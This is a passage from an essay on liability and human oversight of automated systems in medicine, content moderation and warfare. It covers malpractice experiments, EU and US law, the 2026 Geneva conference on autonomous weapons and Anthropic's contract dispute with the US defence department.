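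Blame can also fall on the manufacturer. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but indicated that it had not, so the technician gave another. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had worked on it for months before the public heard about it. An operator seems more likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and she had even a slim chance of preventing it.

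Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and a few chosen cases cannot show how common the pattern is. A court can also hold several parties liable for the same injury, even when headlines blame only one.

### Who is exposed in each position

| Position | Reviewer | Organisation using the system | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Most exposed, because she approved this decision | Usually pays for an employee's carelessness, and may be at fault for rushing her | Can argue that a person made the decision |
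| On the loop | Exposed if she had a real chance to step in | At fault if it gave her too many screens or too little training | At fault if the alarm came too late |
| Over the loop | Nobody reviewed this decision, so blame moves to whoever set the threshold or neglected the audit | The main target | Exposed if it concealed the system's limits |
| Out of the loop | There is none | Exposed for choosing the system | Most exposed, because no human decision came between the software and the harm |

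These are only tendencies. Medical law follows them fairly closely, but American platforms mostly escape liability in every row, and in practice armies do too.

### Four cases for a doctor

To win a malpractice claim, a patient normally has to show that the doctor's care fell below that of a competent colleague and that this caused an injury. Suppose a woman with ovarian cancer needs chemotherapy, and the usual dose is 900 milligrams every three weeks. The hospital's software may recommend that dose, or 4,500 milligrams because of something in her records. The doctor has to choose which of the two doses to give.

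| | Software recommends the usual dose | Software recommends the unusual dose |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, doctor follows it | No injury, so no claim | No injury, so no claim |
| Advice wrong, doctor follows it | Injury, but probably no liability, because she gave the usual care | Injury and probable liability, because she departed from the usual care |
| Advice right, doctor rejects it | Injury and probable liability, because she departed from the usual care | Injury, but probably no liability, because she gave the usual care |
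| Advice wrong, doctor rejects it | No injury, so no claim | No injury, so no claim |

On this reading of American law, which courts have hardly tested, the software's advice makes almost no difference to the doctor's liability. She is safest if she gives the usual dose, so she has a reason to use the software only to confirm what she would have done anyway. Patients who need the unusual dose then lose most of the software's benefit.

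This could change as more doctors use such software. Once competent doctors routinely follow its advice, doing so becomes part of the usual care, and a doctor who rejects correct advice may be careless. But American courts often protect doctors who follow a respectable minority of their colleagues, so the older practice may remain legally safe for years.

English courts judge a doctor's conduct by whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support it, a rule known as the Bolam test. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's commentary on an expert legal statement, concludes that the test still applies when the doctor uses AI.

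### How jurors judge the doctor

Members of the public give the software much more weight than it has in that legal analysis. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave the chemotherapy story to 2,000 American adults. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a lower score suggests greater risk of liability.

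*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. The study included 248 German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

| Dose given | Dose the software recommended | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
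|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Usual | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Unusual | Usual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, the software's support raised the American doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose she gave. Giving the usual dose raised it by only 0.68. In 2023, the software's support raised it by just 0.42 points, still slightly more than giving the usual dose did. German doctors were more lenient than either public, and thought accepting the advice was equally reasonable for either dose.

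Both papers conclude that malpractice law may not discourage doctors from using AI. That conclusion seems fair for a hospital that already has the software, but the evidence comes from one scenario. Participants heard no expert witnesses and did not discuss the case with other jurors, and a difference of half a point on a rating scale may not change a verdict.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In a case about bleeding in the brain, 56 percent sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. That share was 50 percent if the AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly 75 percent if the AI had found it.

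Hindsight makes the radiologist look worse. Suppose nine out of ten of the software's warnings are false alarms. A radiologist who dismisses most of them is doing her job, but the jury sees only the one she should have taken seriously. Telling participants about the AI's error rate helped the radiologist. When she and the AI had both missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third.

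Some of the same researchers then tested whether the order of work matters, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports. Each of the 282 mock jurors read one of two versions of a case. In both, the AI flagged a brain scan, the radiologist saw no bleeding and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. When the radiologist had looked only once, after the AI's warning, nearly 75 percent of those who read that version thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. When the radiologist had read the scan alone first and then looked again, 53 percent thought so.

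This gives hospitals a legal reason to have radiologists record their own view before seeing the software's, which also keeps their view independent. Michael Bernstein, who worked on both studies, told AJMC (2026) that the second reading takes time.

For a radiologist short of time, agreeing with the AI is an easy way to protect herself. If she accepts a false alarm, the patient has needless tests but probably won't sue. If she misses a disease that the AI also missed, the AI's agreement may help her defence. The fear of a lawsuit can therefore reinforce automation bias.

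### When the hospital pays

Patients usually do better to claim against the organisation that treated them than against the doctor. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the health service in England, expects in its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* that claims will be far more likely against the treating NHS organisation than against the software's developer. NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, also have a "non-delegable" duty of care, according to Clyde & Co, which means they remain responsible even if they give the work to someone else.

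A doctor can still be blamed when the hospital pays. NHS Resolution tells clinicians to always check an AI result before making a clinical decision, and advises them to record why they followed or overrode it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review article, cites a September 2026 report that NHS Resolution had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The report also says the General Medical Council, which can strike doctors off, had received referrals about doctors misusing AI.

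Liability is more complicated in the United States because many hospital doctors are independent contractors, and a hospital is less readily liable for their mistakes. A patient may instead argue that the hospital was careless in choosing the software. Hospitals and developers can also agree in advance who will pay, since contracts can shift liability "long before a case reaches court" (Medical Economics, 2025).

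The company behind LumineticsCore, which screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries its system causes. No doctor reads the retinal photographs, so the company would have struggled to blame one. By accepting liability, it also shows clinics that it trusts its product.

### Suing the maker

American courts have been reluctant to apply product liability law to medical software, partly because a doctor makes the final decision. Keeping a doctor in the loop can therefore protect the developer as well as the patient. But *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, lists defective design, poor testing and failure to warn users about known limits as possible grounds for a claim against the developer.

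Recent American cases outside medicine suggest that having a person involved is becoming a weaker defence:

- In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a driver using Autopilot bent down to find his dropped phone, and the car killed a pedestrian. Tesla blamed the driver. A Florida jury assigned him 67 percent of the fault and Tesla 33 percent, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment.
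- In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued the maker of the screening software instead of the employers. In 2024 a judge let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday.
- In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over a chatbot after her son's suicide. In 2025 a judge allowed claims about the app's design to proceed under product liability law.

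The last two were early rulings that decided only that the claims could continue. The Tesla verdict is the most useful for understanding human oversight, because the jury did not let the driver's inattention fully excuse the company that designed the system.

The EU is going further by statute with its new Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. The directive explicitly covers software, including AI. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if one is likely but the system is too complex for the claimant to prove it without excessive difficulty.

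Two parts of the directive make it harder for a maker to avoid liability by blaming the reviewer. A maker owes the victim full compensation even if someone else, such as a careless doctor, contributed to the harm, although it may try to recover some of the money from that person. Courts must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. The preamble gives a machine operator's lack of concentration as an example of foreseeable behaviour, so a maker may struggle to blame a supervisor for losing concentration if its system made that likely.

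A woman whose tumour the software missed would still have to prove that the software was defective, and one miss is not enough, since even good software misses some tumours. The directive also deals mainly with death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software will get nothing under it, and neither will a user whose photograph is taken down.

### Why wrongly removed posts rarely lead to damages

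The user who posted the photograph of a wounded civilian would also struggle to sue in the United States. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, from 1996, bars treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Courts have relied on this to dismiss suits over both removals and harmful posts that stayed up. Another part of the section protects platforms that remove material in good faith because they consider it objectionable.

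The constitutional right to free speech does not help the user either, because it restricts the government, not private companies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be protected speech. Platforms also usually reserve the right to remove posts in their terms of service, which makes a breach of contract claim difficult.

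This protection applies whether a moderator or a classifier removed the photograph. A platform therefore gains little legal advantage by adding a reviewer, and pays no damages for rushing one. The user has to rely on an appeal, which is often more useful than a lawsuit anyway, because she wants the photograph back quickly and suing over one post would cost more than she could win. But a platform that loses an appeal only has to restore the post. The moderator may lose more than the platform if a contractor docks her wages for the mistake.

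EU law leaves more room for damages. Article 54 of the Digital Services Act lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a platform's breach of its duties under the act. A user could presumably sue if software alone rejected her complaint and this cost her money. If a qualified person considered the complaint and made an honest mistake, it is less clear that the platform breached a duty.

### Crimes, accidents and war torts

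A commander whose forces kill civilians by mistake has not necessarily committed a war crime. Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts* that war crimes require a guilty state of mind, usually intention or recklessness. A reckless person sees that an unlawful result is possible and accepts the risk. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court normally sets a higher bar, requiring both intent and knowledge. Such rules exist because a criminal conviction condemns someone morally, which an honest mistake does not deserve.

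A commander can be guilty if they send a weapon into a city knowing that it cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Guilt is harder to assign when nobody misused the weapon. Crootof imagines, for example, an armed system that patrols the sea for enemy warships but sinks a cruise ship.

Command responsibility makes a superior liable for a subordinate's crime if she had effective control, knew or had reason to know of the crime, and failed to prevent or punish it. The doctrine does not settle who answers for a machine's decision, because it requires that someone has committed a crime, and a machine cannot do so because it has no intentions. The result is often called a "responsibility gap", in which people suffer what looks like an atrocity but there is no one a court can fairly punish.

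Putting a person in the loop does not necessarily close the responsibility gap. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado decided to fire, but they believed they were stopping a missile. An officer who approves each name in 20 seconds, knowing that about one in ten is wrong, looks much closer to reckless. Even then, a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court would probably have to prove more than awareness of risk.

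In 2016, Crootof proposed a solution borrowed from tort law, which makes people pay for injuries without convicting them of a crime. A state would be strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war by its autonomous weapons, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Proving that would be very hard, because they would have to trace a mistake through millions of lines of code. She argues that the state is best placed to make the weapons safer and can afford to pay.

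States already pay compensation sometimes, as long as they do not have to admit guilt. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, Iran sued in the International Court of Justice. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction but agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting fault.

One reply to Crootof is that the existing law of state responsibility is enough. A state must already make full reparation when its armed forces violate international law, whether an autonomous weapon is compared to a rifle or to a soldier. Crootof agrees that existing law attributes the weapon's actions to the state that uses it. According to this reply, victims go unpaid because governments are unwilling to pay, and giving the liability a new name will not make them more willing.

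The reply is persuasive about who is responsible, but it does not help everyone who is harmed. Existing law requires a violation, and an attack based on a reasonable mistake may be lawful. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) points out that individual victims also rarely have a right to compensation that they can enforce themselves. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) therefore proposes that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts.

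Strict liability for all civilian harm would also give an army no reason to employ a token reviewer. If the rule covered only autonomous weapons, an army could escape it by having an officer approve each target without really checking.

States have shown little interest in either version, and a rich state might treat compensation as a running cost. Crootof cites about $32 million in American payments to civilians harmed in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007, which is very little compared with the cost of the wars.

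### If the organisation has to pay

An organisation that can blame its reviewer for wrong decisions has little reason to give her more time. If it has to pay for every mistake, it may save money by improving review, but it may also save money by doing without a reviewer.

Suppose a company's software makes 10,000 decisions, and each wrong one that stands costs the company €5,000 in compensation. A rushed reviewer spends 30 seconds on each decision and catches 20 percent of the mistakes. A careful one spends three minutes and catches 60 percent. Both earn €40 an hour, and neither overturns any correct decisions. The table shows the company's total cost for wages and compensation.

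| Wrong decisions by the software | No reviewer | Rushed reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | €500,000 | €403,333 | €220,000 |
| 10 | €50,000 | €43,333 | €40,000 |
| 1 | €5,000 | €7,333 | €22,000 |

Liability gives the company a strong reason to pay for careful review when the software is poor, but a reason to eliminate the reviewer's job when the software is very good. The careful reviewer's small advantage in the middle row would disappear if she wrongly changed even a few correct decisions.

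The result also depends on how many victims claim. If only one in ten does, the company pays the same compensation for 100 mistakes as it would for ten if every victim claimed. It then gains almost nothing from careful review, even though its software is still poor. Few victims are likely to claim where they do not know that an automated decision harmed them, or where the people harmed are dead.

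Making the organisation liable would probably improve conditions for some reviewers and eliminate the jobs of others. Eliminating a job may be the right result where the reviewer's only task is to catch mistakes and the software makes very few.

But compensation is a poor guide to the value of her other work. A refused applicant may want someone to listen to his explanation, and a patient may want to know why she needs an operation. If nobody listens or explains, they have usually suffered no loss that a court would compensate. A company that considers only its legal bills will therefore cut this work first, unless the law separately requires it.

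## Who decides where the person stands

In each of the three sectors, several bodies claim the job of deciding where the person stands. Crootof and Ard would compare them on authority (whether they have the power to decide), competence (whether they know enough to decide well) and legitimacy (whether the people affected have good reason to accept the result). The most competent body often has the weakest claim to legitimacy.

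### A platform's threshold and its reviewers

The policy team that set the removal threshold for gore at 90 percent works in private. It knows how many posts score above each possible threshold and how many moderators are on duty, so it is probably the most competent group to set it. Its authority comes from terms of service that few users read, and the people in the photographs may never have agreed to them.

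After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the confidence threshold at which its software removed posts from the region under several of its rules. The next month, the software took down an Instagram video of dead and injured people, including children, near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza City. The user appealed, but software rejected the appeal too because the classifier's confidence score was so high. The user then took the case to the Oversight Board.

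The Oversight Board is a panel of outside experts that Meta created in 2020 and funds through a trust. It can order Meta to restore or remove individual posts, and Meta has promised to comply unless doing so would break the law. Meta restored the video with a warning screen after the board took the case, and in December the board ruled that the removal had been wrong. The board also noted that Meta had still not returned its thresholds to their earlier levels. It could not order Meta to do so because it can only recommend changes to rules and systems.

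Meta treats the board's orders and recommendations differently. In 2023 the board ordered it to take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would set a much higher confidence threshold for its software to remove many kinds of post. That change affected far more people than any ruling on a single video, and the board could only criticise how Meta made it.

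| Body | What it can order | What platforms do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | Meta must restore or remove a post; advice on rules does not bind it | Meta generally obeys on posts, and by the board's count in late 2025 had acted on about three quarters of over 300 recommendations |
| EU dispute bodies | Nothing binding, though platforms must engage in good faith | Unclear, because platforms do not consistently report back |
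| European Commission | Data, documents and an end to breaches of the Digital Services Act, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover | Some offer changes and others fight, so results can take years |
| National courts in the EU | Restoration of a post, sometimes damages | They must obey a final judgment, which may come years after the removal |

National regulators certify the dispute bodies, so a platform cannot choose its own. These bodies handle far more cases than the Oversight Board, which decides a few dozen a year.

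The European Commission is best placed to find out how a threshold performs, because it can demand internal data. In October 2025, 18 months after opening an investigation, it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had broken the Digital Services Act, partly because their appeal systems did not let users explain themselves or send evidence. A moderator who hears such an appeal has little more information than the software had.

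Courts can go further in an individual case, but they are slower still. In July 2021 Germany's highest civil court ordered Facebook to restore posts it had removed in 2018, because Facebook's terms did not guarantee that users would be told about a removal and get a chance to respond.

This doesn't make a regulator the right body to set the threshold. Violent posts surged within hours on 7 October, and no outside body could have approved a new threshold in time. A government that set thresholds would also be deciding how much lawful speech is removed, which many people would find worse than leaving the choice to Meta. A more modest rule would let the company change its threshold immediately but require it to publish the change and allow outsiders to check a sample of the removals. Under that rule, Meta would have had to defend keeping the lower thresholds for two months.

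### Software that prescribes

In the United States, the FDA decides which medical devices companies may sell, and the states decide who may practise medicine. Under the federal device statute, the FDA may not interfere when a licensed practitioner uses a lawfully sold device to treat a patient. This division works well enough while a person is using the device, but it is less clear for software that writes prescriptions, because the software is a product doing a practitioner's job.

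Utah's pilot, in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions, relies on the state's authority over licensing. Under federal law, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only if a licensed practitioner has prescribed it, and each state decides who counts as one. Utah can therefore relax its own licensing rules, but it cannot waive the federal device statute, which covers software intended to treat disease. The statute's exemption for software that advises clinicians seems unlikely to apply, because Doctronic's software acts in place of a clinician. The pilot thus appears to fall under both state and federal rules, although the FDA can choose not to enforce the federal ones.

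The FDA is better qualified to judge whether the software works, because it has reviewed many similar products. Utah can watch one pilot closely and stop it quickly. Utah's voters also elected the legislature that allowed such experiments, which gives the state some legitimacy, at least for patients who live there.

The Healthy Technology Act, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI count as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs if a state statute authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the product. Either the state or the federal government could therefore block such use. The bill does not require a clinician to check the AI's decisions, so the state or the FDA would decide whether one must, or the manufacturer would if neither did. The bill has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before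 its term ends in early January 2027.

States could use their veto differently. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy. If a state barred an FDA-cleared prescribing system from making independent decisions, the maker might rely on a federal rule that stops states from adding safety requirements to some devices. The state would reply that it was regulating the practice of medicine, which states have the power to do. A court could plausibly accept either argument.

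In practice, hospitals often decide where the clinician stands. They choose whether software reads a scan before or after the radiologist, and how high a score must be to trigger an alert. A hospital knows its own staff and patients, but it does not always know how accurate a model is for those patients. Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* (2025) that 65 percent of American hospitals used predictive models, and only 61 percent of those had tested a model's accuracy on their own data.

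Insurers influence the choice through what they pay for. American billing rules have one code for diabetic eye photographs that a clinician interprets and another for those that software interprets alone. A clinic that could not bill under the second code would have little reason to buy autonomous software.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, began a trial in six states in January 2026 in which companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments. Medicare put a person in the loop by requiring a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse, but it also gave the clinician's employer a financial incentive to favour refusals, because the companies earn a share of the money that refusals save.

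Patients can vote for a state legislator who wants doctors to check prescriptions, but they have no vote on their hospital's alert threshold and probably do not know there is one.

### The Geneva conference

Each state decides for itself whether its soldiers are in, on or over the loop, since no international regulator approves weapons. States bind one another mainly by treaty. The main forum for discussing autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. It regulates particular weapons through separate protocols, each of which binds only the states that join it.

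The convention's seventh review conference ran in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to the early hours of 21 November. Members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. They could not adopt an agenda, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the rival proposals with the final document.

| | What the expert group would produce | Deadline | Meetings |
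|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| What the conference adopted | An instrument whose legal status is still open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

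The United States argued that states could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Jurist reports that Russia said the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

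*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened on the last night. Supporters of a treaty began with a "framework protocol" and fell back to a plain protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the text on the screen at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of those words. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

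States therefore agreed that a group of government experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", a document on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how armies should put it into practice. The group will also consider whether the law needs developing and recommend whether states should adopt the document as a binding protocol. It next meets in March 2027.

Its previous mandate, from 2023, was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The experts have therefore moved from listing what a document might contain to writing it. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are fair,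 since the experts can now draft rules, but any state that opposes a treaty can still block one in 2028.

According to 日本時事新聞, the elements that the experts will start from already call for responsible human command, limits on the targets, duration and area of an operation, a way to switch the weapon off where feasible, and measures against automation bias. They do not ban any weapon, and they leave out systems where the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the time. Like the ICRC's proposals, they would therefore probably not cover an officer who approves names from a software list.

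### Voting instead of consensus

One good argument for waiting for consensus is that a treaty the United States, Russia and China refuse to join would restrict other countries' weapons but not theirs. Japan's government made a similar point in 2024, when it called for every state with advanced technology to participate.

The drawback is delay. Crootof and Ard point out that later rules are usually better informed but harder to impose, because users have already invested in the technology. The convention's best precedent is its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed before any army had used such lasers in war. Armies are already buying drones that can select targets, so a protocol drafted in 2028 would have to take weapons away from them.

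The UN General Assembly decides by vote. On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the convention's members to begin negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The resolution is not binding, and the Geneva conference did not follow it three weeks later.

The Assembly can also adopt a treaty itself. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and the Assembly adopted the text by vote a few days later. States that had voted against it were free not to join. A treaty on autonomous weapons adopted this way could ban weapons that target people, at least for its members, and might make other armies more reluctant to use them. It would have more legitimacy than an agreement among a few powers, but it would not bind the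 armies most likely to build the weapons.

The United States and China can make commitments for two of those armies without waiting for other countries. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this, according to Voice of America. China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front", was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

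"Involved" could describe an officer who approves each target or one who switched the weapon on that morning. "Under human control" is stronger, but it leaves open whether the control must apply to each attack. A 2024 understanding between Presidents Xi and Biden was narrower and clearer, because it concerned human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and the White House put it in writing. The 2026 statements have no agreed meaning and no means of verification, so they are a reason for further talks but do not set a rule for where the person must stand.

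### When the supplier sets a limit

A software supplier can also try to decide where the person stands. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, tried to do this by contract with the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War).

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

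Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Defense Department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the company had set its limits because it knew how the model fails. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treated the dispute as a matter of authority. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it.

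Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with the company.

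The limit itself gave Anthropic very little control because it was purely contractual. The company could not enforce it through the software or see directly how the department used Claude. The government version recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic had no access to them. Anthropic therefore had less power than a person over the loop, since it could only rely on the department to honor the contract.

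American policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, allows autonomous weapons that pass senior review, so "all lawful uses" would presumably include them. The contract was stricter than the law, and the two sides disagreed about whether a supplier may insist on stricter limits.

The litigation split in two because the government had used two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief:

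- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had no basis under the first statute for calling it a supply chain risk. She accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers.
- In Washington, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one on 25 September, under the second statute. The majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion.

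The two courts differed largely over how far to trust the government's judgment. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining claim was that it could not trust the company. The D.C. Circuit thought Hegseth was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology. In April it had already declined to suspend the exclusion, citing the danger of judges managing how the department "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

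On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the California ruling does not undo the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld.

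The California case was mainly about punishment and procedure, and the Washington case was about what the department may exclude from its supply chain. Neither court had to decide whether a person should approve each use of force. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not require the department to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms.

The case against letting suppliers set such limits is serious. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the department faces uncertainty in its operations when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Nobody elected Anthropic, and another supplier might use the same power to obstruct a war it disliked or help one it favoured. But it is quite ordinary for a company to sell a product only for uses it considers safe. Anthropic could not switch Claude off mid-operation, so the uncertainty was about the contract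 rather than whether the software would work.

Competition weakens a supplier's limit more than either argument does. If one company refuses to support autonomous weapons and another is willing to, the department can buy from the second, and the people those weapons might kill are no safer. It would take a law to make every supplier observe the limit.

### Who has the data, and who can act in time

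| | Content moderation | Medicine | Warfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | The platform; the Commission can demand it | Hospitals, insurers and manufacturers; regulators see part of it | The armed force, which can keep it secret |
| Who can act quickly | The platform, within hours | The hospital, by switching the software off | The commander |
| Who speaks for those harmed | The user, if she appeals; often nobody for the people in the picture | The patient or her lawyer, if she learns of the mistake | The ICRC, campaigners and sympathetic states |

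Whoever runs the system usually has the data and can act quickly, so they will nearly always decide first where the person stands, and others will review that decision. Reviewers can do little without data. The Commission can require a platform to show how its threshold performs, and the FDA can ask a manufacturer for test results, but the diplomats in Geneva have to write rules for target selection with no right to see how often an army's software was wrong.

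Of the three fields, warfare is where the people harmed have the least influence and where reviewers know the least. The parties in the Anthropic cases were a company and a government. Outsiders, including Catholic theologians and retired officers, filed briefs, but nobody represented the people an autonomous weapon might kill.

Congress is probably best able to narrow this gap for the American military, because it controls the budget and its committees can demand classified records. The Senate committee's bill would require targeting records that these committees could review. But their members are accountable to American voters rather than to the people in the targeted building.
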